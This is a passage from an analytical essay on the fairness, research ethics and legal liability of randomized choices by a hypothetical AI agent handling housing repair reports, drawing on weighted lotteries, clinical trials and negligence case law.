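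In *Randomization in Criminal Justice* (Harcourt, Harel and colleagues, 2009), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that theories of punishment always reach a point where evidence and principles cannot settle a decision, and that officials should then draw lots instead of relying on a hunch. For example, a judge might draw a sentence at random from the range the law sets for the crime. Harcourt opposes choosing whom to accuse by lot, and he opposes drawing sentences for murder and pickpocketing from the same pool.

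Broome's argument doesn't support holding a separate lottery for each offender's sentence, because a court can divide prison time. If nothing favours six months over twelve for a certain assault, the court can give every such offender nine, so that both the procedure and the result are equal. Harcourt's proposal that legislators choose a single fixed sentence for a crime by lottery would also treat those offenders alike.

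### Softmax against the same standard

The repair agent usually draws between three actions for one tenant, so there are no competing claims. To compare softmax with Broome's standard, suppose that three tenants with claims of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 compete for the last engineer slot, and that the agent uses these numbers as its values. The works discussed here don't include this comparison, so the figures below are a new calculation.

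| How the authority fills the slot | Claim 1.0 | Claim 0.9 | Claim 0.2 | Both conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest claim wins | 100% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Equal lottery | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | No |
| Proportional lottery | 47.6% | 42.9% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Softmax, beta 5 | 61.5% | 37.3% | 1.1% | Yes |
| Softmax, beta 20 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Proportional lottery between the top two | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | Only between those two |

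Softmax meets both conditions at any positive, finite beta, because it always gives a stronger claim a higher chance and never gives anyone zero. But the conditions are weak. A chance of one in ten million meets the second, yet a tenant given that chance could fairly say that the authority had effectively overridden their claim.

Proportional weights depend on the ratios between claims, while softmax weights depend on the gaps, so no single beta makes the two agree here. A beta of about 1.05 matches the proportional odds between the first two tenants, but matching the odds between the first and the third takes a beta of about 2.01. Raising beta to keep out the weakest claim also lowers the chances of the tenant whose claim is nearly as strong as the best. At beta 20, that tenant's chance is less than a seventh of the first tenant's, though their claims differ by a tenth.

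Proportional weights need a scale on which zero means that the person is owed nothing. The repair agent's values have no true zero, and adding 1 to all of them would leave its softmax choices unchanged. But a proportional lottery on the new numbers would raise the third tenant's chance from 9.5% to 23.5%, even though nobody's heating had changed. Softmax has a fault too, because it gives a chance even to people with no claim. If the third tenant had no claim, softmax at beta 5 would still give that tenant a chance of about 0.4%, while a proportional lottery would give none.

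A designer can make softmax choose in proportion to claims by setting beta to 1 and using the logarithm of each claim as its value, since exp(log claim) equals the claim. The main problem is therefore the values used in the formula. The agent's values estimate how well things are likely to turn out, which may depend on factors that don't affect anyone's claim. Suppose two tenants are equally cold, but one lives farther from the depot, and the longer drive lowers the value of that visit from 1.0 to 0.9. Their claims are equal, so each should have a 50% chance. Softmax at beta 5 gives the nearer tenant 62.2% and the other 37.8%. The designer could change those odds by adjusting beta, but the tenants' claims don't determine what beta should be.

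### Scarce medicines in Pittsburgh

Weighted lotteries have also decided who gets a medicine. In the spring of 2020, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) did not have enough remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, for all its eligible patients. In *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, White, McCreary and colleagues (2022) describe how UPMC's 21 hospitals in western Pennsylvania used a weighted lottery to allocate 55 courses of treatment among 93 patients over 24 days. They believe it was the first weighted lottery for scarce treatments in clinical medicine.

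Staff set a baseline chance by comparing the supply with the number of patients they expected. They then adjusted it for each patient:

- up by a quarter for patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods
- up by a quarter for essential workers, such as nurses, bus drivers and grocery staff
- down by half for patients whom doctors expected to die within a year from another condition
- down by half for patients already on a ventilator or a heart-lung machine, once evidence emerged that the drug helped them less

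In the worked example, the baseline chance of getting the drug is 50%, and the patient is a nurse's aide from a disadvantaged neighbourhood. The increases for job and neighbourhood add up to half of the baseline, which raises the patient's chance to 75%. The computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the patient gets the drug if the number is 75 or lower. It draws 11, so the patient gets the drug.

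The weights changed the odds as intended. Essential workers had an average chance of 60%, compared with 47% in an unweighted lottery, and patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had 57% instead of 48%. For patients near the end of life, the chance fell from 42% to 26%. With only 93 patients, the differences in who actually got the drug were not statistically significant. Black and white patients received it at nearly the same rate, 61% and 59%.

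This lottery was only partly based on claims in Broome's sense. The Pennsylvania Department of Health justified higher chances for disadvantaged areas as a way to redress inequities that made the pandemic worse there, which is close to the view that society owed those patients something. The lower chances for dying patients were meant to improve results for the population as a whole, which Broome would treat as a benefit that may override fairness. When both kinds of reason go into one set of weights, a patient who loses can't easily tell whether the hospital thought the claim was weak or thought the drug would do more good elsewhere.

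In December 2021, UPMC held a second lottery, for 450 doses of an antibody treatment that helped to prevent COVID-19 in people with weak immune systems. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) reports that 10,834 patients were in the draw. Those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries instead of one. They made up 16.6% of the patients and won 29.1% of the doses, so each had about a 7.3% chance of being offered one, compared with 3.5% for everyone else.

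Only 125 of the 450 lottery winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 did not answer repeated calls, and 46 turned out to be ineligible, for example because they had COVID-19 at the time. Black patients won 9.1% of the doses, more than their 7.1% share of the pool. But only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the injection, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners, so Black patients made up 2.4% of the people treated. The draw worked as planned, and most of the inequality arose afterwards. This was probably partly because staff phoned patients directly instead of going through the patients' own doctors, and because some patients had to pay for the injection, although the drug itself was free.

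UPMC repeated the lottery as supplies arrived, and by February 2022 everyone in the pool had received an offer. For most patients, the lottery therefore determined only how long they waited for the drug.

### The choices made before the draw

The legal scholar Carol Brown argues in *Casting Lots* (2005) that lotteries deceive people, because officials usually make important non-random decisions first and the draw then hides them. The Pittsburgh antibody lottery illustrates her criticism. More than 200,000 UPMC patients were potentially eligible, but a committee sorted them into three groups by medical risk and let only the highest-risk group into the first draw. That decision excluded about 95% of the patients before anyone drew a number. It may well have been right, and McCreary and colleagues describe it openly, but it affected far more people than the lottery's weights did.

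Brown starts with *The Antelope*, an early US Supreme Court case about Africans whom slave traders had captured. A lower court recommended casting lots to settle who had a right to which captives, but the Supreme Court rejected this in favour of a more individual assessment. The courts had already accepted that people could be property, which was the worst decision in the case, and no lottery could have made it fair.

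Brown also objects that lotteries ignore need, merit and other differences between people. Weights can account for these differences, but each weight is another non-random decision, so Brown's first objection applies more strongly to a weighted lottery. The authority can reduce this problem by publishing the weights, the entry rules and the reasons for those rules. The repair agent's list of permitted actions and its estimated values are also non-random decisions, and an ombudsman should examine them before looking at any random number.

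### A visa lottery weighted by wages

The United States now runs a much larger weighted lottery for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire foreign workers for jobs that normally require a degree. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, and employers usually ask for more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each worker one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the job offer reaches. The rule took effect on February 27, 2026, and The National Law Review (2026) reports that the government completed the first selection under it by March 31.

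A worker with four entries has less than four times the overall chance of a worker with one, because nobody can win twice. If each wage level supplied a quarter of the candidates and half of all candidates won, the chances would be roughly 26%, 45%, 59% and 70% from the lowest level to the highest.

This lottery would meet both of Jain and colleagues' conditions if wage level measured the strength of a worker's claim. But the department says its purpose is to encourage employers to offer higher wages and to favour more skilled workers, and these policy goals don't show that a senior engineer is owed a visa more than a junior one. Wage levels are also relative to others in the same occupation and area, so a top-level worker in a modestly paid field can get four entries while a higher-earning beginner in a lucrative field gets one. As with softmax, a lottery can satisfy the formal conditions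 while its weights serve the designer's own aims.

The older system gave workers closer to equal chances. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security began counting each worker once, so that registering through several employers no longer improved their odds. The Diversity Visa lottery still requires equal chances within each region. Early results of the new rule look as the department intended. The law firm Adams and Reese, in *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*, finds that selections leaned heavily towards mid-level and senior jobs. The firm notes that the registration fee had risen from $10 to $215, which made employers choosier about whom they registered, so the weights may not account for the whole shift.

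### Whether people accept the result

People may think a lottery is the wrong way to decide even when it is fair. In experiments Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen reported in 2010, many participants opposed a coin toss even though they agreed that nothing favoured one option over the other. They objected most in cases of life and death, even when they thought both people should have the same chance of survival. An actual coin also bothered them more than the abstract idea of choosing at random. This fits Elster's account of why people resist lotteries.

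Pittsburgh's experience with a remdesivir lottery was more encouraging, though the evidence is thin because it is the impression of someone who ran the lottery rather than a survey of the people who lost. Douglas White, the ethicist who helped design it, said in The New York Times' *Who Gets the Covid-19 Vaccine First?* that patients accepted the results even when they lost. He suspected this was because the hospital explained its reasons openly and applied the same rules to a hospital president and a homeless person.

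*Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary, 2024) includes the answers the hospital prepared for staff to give when people objected. If a relative asked why their grandmother couldn't have remdesivir, staff were to say that the lottery had not selected her and that she would still get every other treatment the doctors thought would help. If accused of playing God, they were to explain that there was too little medicine and that a lottery was the fairest way to apply the same rules to everyone. Unlike a letter telling a tenant that a report "did not need a visit", these answers don't deny the patient's need. The housing authority could give the first answer only when it had no engineers left to send.

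## What clinical trials require before people are randomized

Hospitals also randomly assign patients to one of two treatments when they have enough of both, to find out which works better. Such a clinical trial is the closest precedent for an AI system that explores, because both give some people a treatment partly so that others can learn from the result.

Random assignment matters because other ways of choosing distort the comparison. Suppose the housing authority finds that boilers break down again less often after a booked visit than after a same-day repair. The only reason may be that housing officers sent same-day engineers to the oldest boilers. A boiler's age can't influence a random draw, so with enough tenants the two groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured.

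### Equipoise

A doctor owes each patient the best available care, and assigning treatment at random seems to break that duty. The usual justification is equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Requiring equipoise protects patients from care known to be worse.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that the common understanding of equipoise made trials almost impossible. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) traces one version to Charles Fried, who held that a doctor may offer a trial only while personally uncertain. But few doctors are perfectly undecided, and early results would sway many of the rest. Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, requires honest disagreement among expert practitioners about which treatment is better. A doctor who leans towards one drug can still enrol patients, because equally competent colleagues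 would prescribe the other.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects that a patient must decide what to do now, which is a different question from what anyone is justified in believing. If the evidence gives drug A a 70% chance of being better than drug B, and the two are otherwise alike, a patient should take A even though experts still disagree. Evans and London, in *Equipoise and the Criteria for Reasonable Action*, reply that researchers can still use equipoise to reconcile research with medical practice and to decide when to start and stop a trial. Hellman's objection is hard to answer for a patient who cares only about her own treatment, but a patient who is willing to help settle the question could still reasonably agree to be randomized.

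The repair agent's closures fail every version of the test. The agent rates closing far below the other actions, and heating engineers agree that a broken boiler shouldn't be left alone. It is less clear whether sending an engineer today is better than booking a visit, because an engineer with a few days' notice might bring the right parts.

Softmax doesn't reflect how open the question is, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the agent's estimates. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, comes closer to equipoise. *reBandit* (2024) explains that classical Thompson sampling gives someone the treatment with a probability equal to the probability that it helps.

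Suppose the agent estimates that a same-day engineer is better than a booked visit by 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2. The booked visit has about a 31% chance of being the better action, so Thompson sampling chooses it about 31% of the time. If later evidence reduces the standard error to 0.02, Thompson sampling chooses the booked visit about 3 times in 10 million. Softmax at beta 5 chooses it 38% of the time at either standard error.

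Even Thompson sampling reflects only the system's own uncertainty. A newly installed agent may lack information that any heating engineer could provide, such as how often boilers restart by themselves. To meet Freedman's standard, the authority would have to ask the engineers before letting the agent learn this by randomizing decisions that affect tenants.

### Consent and outside review

Even when two treatments are in perfect equipoise, a patient may refuse to be randomized, perhaps because she fears one drug's side effects. Informed consent protects her right to refuse.

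In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (June 2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported on an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users. Facebook had shown some of them fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative posts. Those who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

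The effects were small, but the public reaction was strong. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of an online textbook on social research, identifies two main complaints, that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. PNAS soon published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which quotes the researchers' defence that the work was consistent with Facebook's data policy. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* attributes the controversy less to the study's effects than to the unequal relationship between researchers and users.

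Terms of service may warn people that a company does research, but they don't describe a particular experiment or its risks. Neither would a sentence about "automated decisions" in a tenancy agreement, and a tenant can't leave a landlord as easily as a user can leave a website. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which researchers should tell participants about the AI, the data processing and the logging, and participants should consent actively, with no pre-ticked boxes. The guidelines also suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the trial.

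Asking for consent sometimes defeats the purpose. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that decides how to respond to accounts that may be copying data from Instagram and Facebook, for example by making a user solve a puzzle that is hard for software. It keeps trying different responses because abusers learn to get around them. Compared with hand-written rules, it cut the volume of abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, without harming the measures of ordinary use. Meta could hardly ask abusers for consent, but honest users get the puzzles too.

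*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) accepts that research without consent may be justifiable when the public interest is at stake, or when consent is impossible and taking part doesn't affect people's autonomy. An ethics committee should review such decisions where one is available. Outside review protects people from researchers who are too keen on their own project, and it is easy to adopt. A housing authority could ask a university ethics committee to examine the agent's list of possible actions and the probability of each before launch. The authority would have trouble arguing that consent is impossible, because it has every tenant's contact details.

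### Concealment, registration and stopping rules

Even a fair draw can produce a biased trial if a doctor knows the next result. If the next patient will get the new drug, the doctor might enrol a healthier patient instead of a very sick one. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding each assignment until the patient is in the trial. Blinding, by contrast, hides the treatment after assignment. Many trials conceal assignments in sealed, opaque envelopes. *GoPerio*, the protocol for a trial of text messages about oral hygiene, uses a website that assigns a treatment only after staff enter all the patient's details. The equivalent for the repair agent is to lock each tenant's message before anyone can learn the random number, as in the commitment schemes for proving that a draw was honest.

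Registration requires researchers to publish their plan before they start, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. A learning algorithm's later policies depend on data that don't exist yet, so researchers can't publish them all in advance. They can instead register the rule the algorithm uses to update itself, without changing it afterward.

Stopping rules protect participants from a trial that continues after the answer is clear. They also protect the result, because researchers who keep checking will eventually see a difference that is only luck. If two treatments are equally good and researchers test for a difference at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Trials therefore set stricter thresholds for early checks and often let an independent committee decide whether to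 stop.

A softmax policy with a fixed beta never stops randomizing. One year of the repair agent's closures is enough to estimate how often boilers restart by themselves. A second year would leave another 1,127 tenants without a visit and narrow the margin of error by less than a third.

### The newborns and the urn

Doctors can also change the odds while a trial is running, so that fewer patients get the treatment that is doing badly. The best-known example concerns extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine does the work of a patient's heart and lungs. For many years, at least 80% of newborns with one severe form of lung failure died under conventional care. By 1985, several hospitals reported that 80% or more survived with ECMO. But these figures came from different places and times, so doctors could still doubt the comparison.

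Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, used a method called randomized play-the-winner. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment:

1. For each infant, draw a ball at random, give that treatment and put the ball back.
2. If the infant survives, add a ball for the same treatment.
3. If the infant dies, add a ball for the other treatment.

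The first infant got ECMO and survived, which raised the odds that the next infant would get ECMO to 2 to 1. The second got conventional care and died, which raised the odds to 3 to 1. The next ten infants all got ECMO and survived, and the twelfth had a 92% chance of being assigned to it.

Eleven infants survived with ECMO, and the only infant on conventional care died. *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule*, a commentary in the same journal, explained why the method is attractive. A conventional trial that succeeds in showing a difference has an ethical problem, because many of its patients got the worse treatment.

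Critics replied that one death is very little evidence about conventional care, since that infant might have been sicker than the others. The result is also statistically weak. If the two treatments were equally good and the infant who died would have died with either, the urn would still have given ECMO to all 11 survivors about 5.1% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of conventional care doubles the probability to about 10%.

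*Beyond ATE* (2025) describes the same conflict in online experiments. If an algorithm quickly abandons the option that seems worse, it protects participants but collects too little data on that option to measure the difference well.

Two later trials kept the odds even for longer.

| Trial | How it assigned infants | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Odds shifted after each result | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
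| Boston, 1989 | Even odds until four infants in one group had died, then ECMO for everyone | 1 of 29 | 4 of 10 |
| Britain, 1996 | Even odds until the trial stopped early | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The British figures count infants by the treatment the trial assigned, although only 84% of the ECMO group received it. An independent committee saw a clear advantage for ECMO and advised the organisers to stop recruiting, which they did in November 1995. Elbourne (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant*, combined these three trials with another small American one and estimated that the risk of death with ECMO was 44% of the risk with conventional care.

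If the 92 British infants on conventional care had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more would have lived. Anyone who already trusted the 1985 result could call those deaths avoidable. But Elbourne notes that two American trials had unusual designs that made their results hard to interpret, and that only the British trial reported on later disability. That mattered because ECMO might have saved infants but left them with serious damage. *The Story of ECMO*, a much later retrospective, nevertheless calls the 1985 trial the critical one.

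Shifting the odds reduced the number of infants who got the worse treatment, but it didn't settle whether the trial should have offered that treatment at all.

### A learning algorithm that sends toothbrushing reminders

Some recent health trials randomize with an algorithm that learns during the trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt before their usual brushing time. It used a form of Thompson sampling and updated its policy every Sunday with data from everyone's electric toothbrush, so people who joined late benefited from what it had learned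 from earlier participants.

The trial met most of the conditions above. A university ethics board approved the protocol and the consent procedure. The researchers registered the trial and designed the algorithm to run without major changes during the trial.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers also kept the app's probabilities within a fixed range, away from 0 and 1. For MiWaves, a similar app to help young adults use less cannabis, *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8. These limits keep every inverse weight (1 divided by the probability) at 5 or below, so researchers can use the records to test other policies.

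The limits also mean that MiWaves withholds a prompt at least one time in five, even when its algorithm estimates that the prompt would almost certainly help, so there is no equipoise in those cases. The researchers gave up a little benefit to participants for better data, which seems acceptable when participants have agreed to take part and the loss is one phone notification.

For each decision, Oralytics saved the data the algorithm had about the participant, the action and its propensity, the random seeds, and the code version. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers recomputed the algorithm's parameters after each update in both trials and matched them to the logs. In HeartSteps, an earlier exercise app, the algorithm used estimates when step counts arrived late, but the real counts later overwrote those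 estimates, so nobody could reconstruct the decisions based on them.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff in two trials watched for faults and ranked them as red, yellow or green. Red covered anything that harmed participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, such as far too many prompts or a probability outside the permitted range. Neither of these two problems occurred in either trial.

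The faults that did occur came from the software around the random draw. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, affecting 23 participants the first time and 24 the second, and another error made the data of 7 of the 79 participants unusable. On the first day of MiWaves, the researchers removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not register the change, and one person received the decision meant for another.

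Both teams had planned for failures. If Oralytics couldn't reach its algorithm, the phone used a schedule it had saved earlier, and if the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent prompts with probability one half. A coin toss is a reasonable fallback when both actions are harmless, but if the repair agent fell back on equal chances for its three actions, a two-day failure would close about 180 reports.

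Trella, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm had learned anything or whether its apparent learning was due to chance. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no effect in that situation. The real algorithm's growing confidence stood out from these simulations in some situations, such as evening prompts for people who brushed poorly and had received few prompts. For morning prompts to similar people who had received more prompts, the apparent learning was probably chance. Without logged propensities and a check like this, a supplier could present the morning result as a discovery.

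### Do people object to experiments as such?

An authority that randomizes decisions about its tenants might dismiss their complaints as a general dislike of experiments. There is some evidence of such a dislike. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes a summary by Meyer and colleagues (2019), who ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine areas of life. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, and of giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of assigning people to A or B at random to find out which was better, even when they had no reason to prefer either.

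Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, attribute the aversion to how ratings are averaged. Suppose half the participants rate policy A at 5 and B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3. If everyone rates the experiment at 1 because it includes the policy they dislike, people seem to object to experiments even though each of them objects only to one policy. Dietvorst and colleagues tested seven of the nine scenarios, and the aversion disappeared in all seven once they corrected for this.

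Heck, Chabris and colleagues then ran five preregistered studies (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020) in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment. Some people still approved of each policy but objected to the experiment. Meyer also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The aversion is probably real for some people and some questions, but less common than the first study suggested.

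The research can't explain away a complaint about a closed heating report, because tenants would object just as strongly if the authority closed every report like theirs. It would be relevant if they accepted either sending everyone an engineer the same day or booking everyone a later visit, and objected only to choosing between the two at random.

### When exploration could still be defended

Suppose the authority's engineers honestly disagree about whether booked visits lead to fewer repeat breakdowns. The authority could defend a random comparison if it first showed that its existing records couldn't settle the question. It would also have to remove closing from the options, leave out tenants for whom a few cold days could be dangerous, such as those with a new baby, and give the remaining tenants a real chance to refuse.

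The authority would also have to show that it was experimenting on no more people than necessary. If 15% of boilers break down again after a same-day repair, and the authority wants to detect a fall to 10%, the formula for comparing two groups in an audit requires about 680 tenants per group, or fewer than 1,400 in all. Softmax at beta 5 gives a booked visit to about 37,300 tenants in the first year and continues indefinitely.

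Randomization may be defensible even without equipoise. Healthy volunteers take part in early drug trials that can't improve their health, and most people accept this if the risk is low and the volunteers understand it. An AI system may likewise choose an action it rates as worse for someone if the possible harm is small and the person has agreed, as when MiWaves withholds prompts.

The authority could even use this approach to study boilers that restart by themselves. It could ask tenants whether they would wait three hours before an engineer sets out, with a button to call one sooner. Those who agreed would provide the same information as the closures, without anyone spending the night in a cold flat.

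## Who is liable when chance selects the harmful action

Suppose the 1.1% draw closes a report in January, and the tenant catches pneumonia after several nights without heating. The tenant loses €20,000, and either kind of visit would have prevented the illness. The tenant can sue the authority for negligence or the supplier for a defective product. Both will probably answer that the closure was bad luck.

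### Duty and breach

Negligence, the common-law claim for careless harm, has four parts: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Duty is easy to establish here. A landlord that takes repair reports has to handle them with reasonable care. The supplier has no contract with the tenant, but British manufacturers have owed a duty to the people who use their products since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932).

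Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Here it has to lie in the authority's decisions to keep closure on the list of actions and to run the agent at a beta of 5, because nobody could have made the random draw of 0.993 more carefully. The authority could see the odds when it made those decisions, since the agent calculates them before every draw.

The authority could point out that the risk to any one tenant was small. If 1% of closures lead to an illness like this, a report has about a 1 in 8,900 chance of ending in one. Courts excuse some small risks. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman in the road outside the ground. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the club had not been negligent. But the authority takes its risk 100,000 times a year, so it should expect about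 11 such illnesses annually, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 78,000.

American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. At €20,000 each, the 11 illnesses come to an expected loss of about €225,000 a year. Suppose a same-day visit costs €200 and a booked one €80. If the authority bars closing and changes nothing else, 62% of the 1,127 tenants get an engineer that day and the rest get a booked visit, at a total cost of about €174,000. That is less than the expected loss, so keeping the option to close was careless under this formula.

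Raising beta to 20 would also nearly end the closures, but it would cost about €3.3 million because about 25,000 booked visits would become same-day visits. The tenant's lawyer should therefore challenge the list of actions rather than the value of beta.

The formula can also favour the authority. If the average visit cost more than €200, letting some tenants fall ill would be cheaper than sending anybody, which is one reason to be wary of judging care by arithmetic. The authority could easily remove the risk to tenants by deleting one item from a list, and in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), a case about an oil spill that caught fire, the judges held that a reasonable person acts even on a small risk when it is easy to remove.

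The authority's best defence may be that its housing officers also used to close about 1% of these reports, although nobody set their rate as someone did the agent's. A defendant with a good reason for randomizing, such as a quantilizer's protection against wrong scores, is in a stronger position. A court would then look for carelessness in how the wrong scores were produced.

### Would the tenant have fallen ill anyway?

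The tenant must also show that the breach caused the harm, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without it. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a doctor carelessly sent away a man who had drunk poisoned tea. His widow lost her case because he would probably have died even with treatment. A court therefore has to imagine what would have happened without the breach, and there are at least three ways to do that when the agent acts randomly.

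One possible comparison is with a fresh draw from the same policy, but this is the wrong comparison because it leaves the breach in place and changes only the result of the draw. With a fresh draw, the tenant would have had a 98.9% chance of a visit and so seems to win easily. But if the policy were much worse and closed 60% of reports, a fresh draw would probably have closed the report again, and the supplier would escape liability.

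Another is to change the policy but keep the random numbers. The Gumbel-max method makes this precise. It uses the version of softmax in which the agent adds noise to each action's score and takes the highest total. Suppose the noise for the closed report was as follows:

| Action | Beta 5 × value | Noise | Total at beta 5 | Total at beta 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an engineer today | 5.0 | −0.3 | 4.7 | 19.7 |
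| Book a visit this week | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 18.4 |
| Close the report | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

At beta 5, the system chooses closing because that option's noise is unusually high. If closing is barred and the noise stays the same, the tenant gets a booked visit. At beta 20, the tenant gets an engineer that day.

If nobody recorded the noise, an expert can consider only the combinations of noise in which closing ranks first. An engineer ranks second in 62.2% of them and a booked visit in 37.8%, so those would have been the tenant's chances of each had closing not been an option.

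Researchers use the same method on language models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs two models on the same noise to compare them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model draws A. The method implies that if A's probability had been 0.7, the model would certainly still have drawn A, because the change only made A more likely.

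*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token the model drew. If A's probability had fallen to 0.5, the method would still give an 83% chance of drawing A again. This bias towards the actual outcome helps defendants who argue that the harm would have happened anyway.

The third comparison is with a deterministic system that always sends an engineer. Under that system, the tenant would certainly have had a visit. But the comparison may assume too much, because the authority owed reasonable care, and a policy that sometimes books a visit for later in the week might well be reasonable.

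| Imagined alternative | Chance of any visit | Chance of an engineer the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the same policy | 98.9% | 61.5% |
| Closing barred, same Gumbel noise, not recorded | 100% | 62.2% |
| Closing barred, same single random number | 100% | 0% |
| The same, but with the engineer listed just before closing | 100% | 100% |
| Always send an engineer | 100% | 100% |

The middle rows differ because the repair agent can make its random choice in more than one way. If it draws a single number between 0 and 1, a ban on closing gives the top of the range to whichever remaining action the programmer listed last. Each action is equally common in all these versions, so outcome data can't show which answer is right. An exact replay could show which number the agent drew, but not which change of policy to imagine.

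This makes no difference to the tenant with pneumonia, because any visit would have been enough and ruling out closing guarantees one. It would matter to a tenant who collapsed on the first night, when only a same-day engineer could have helped. I don't think compensation should depend on the order in which a programmer typed three lines. I would use the 62.2%, which is also the chance of a same-day engineer under a fresh draw from the corrected policy. That tenant would win, because 62.2% is above one half.

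### Compensation for a lost chance

Causation is harder to prove if a careful authority could also have closed some reports at random. If a court thinks a rate of 0.6% would have been acceptable, then with the same random numbers, the careful policy would still have closed 600 of the 1,127 reports. The chance that the breach harmed any given tenant is then only 47%, so every tenant loses, even though the authority caused 527 extra closures. If the acceptable rate were 0.5%, the chance would be 56%, and every tenant who fell ill would recover full damages. American courts often apply the same threshold in toxic chemical cases by asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk.

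A tenant would prefer to imagine a fresh draw from the careful policy, which would have gone well 99.4% of the time. Each tenant is right individually, but all 1,127 can make this argument, even though the careful policy would still have closed about 600 reports. Reusing the random numbers at least gives answers for individual tenants that add up to the right total.

The doctrine of loss of chance avoids all-or-nothing results by treating the lost chance itself as the damage and awarding a matching share of the loss. Here each tenant who fell ill would get 47% of €20,000, or about €9,350. Over 11 illnesses the authority would pay about €105,000, which is what the extra closures cost.

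Courts disagree about whether to compensate people for a lost chance. English courts have long done so in some contract cases. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a finalist in a beauty contest won damages because the organiser had deprived her of a chance at one of twelve prizes. English courts reject such claims for most physical injuries. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority* (1987), a hospital's delay took away a boy's 25% chance of avoiding a permanent hip disability, and the House of Lords awarded nothing for it. The Lords again refused compensation, by three votes to two, in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), which concerned a delayed cancer diagnosis. French courts widely compensate people for lost chances. Many American states do so in medical cases, including Massachusetts since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), but Texas has refused.

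The doctrine fits a random agent better than it fits these medical cases. In *Hotson*, the injury had probably determined whether the hip would recover before the boy reached the hospital, and the 25% figure reflected the doctors' uncertainty about the outcome. The agent's odds are exact, and the authority can read them from a log.

Even so, negligence requires actual damage. The expected loss averages about €2.25 per report across all 100,000 reports, but a tenant who got a visit can't sue just for having been at risk. Tenants who were only cold for a few nights would probably have to rely on the landlord's duties under the tenancy.

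### Is a rare bad draw a manufacturing defect?

Under product liability, the tenant may not have to prove carelessness. American law distinguishes two main kinds of defect in the product itself. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a weak spot in one glass bottle, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect affects every unit, and the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

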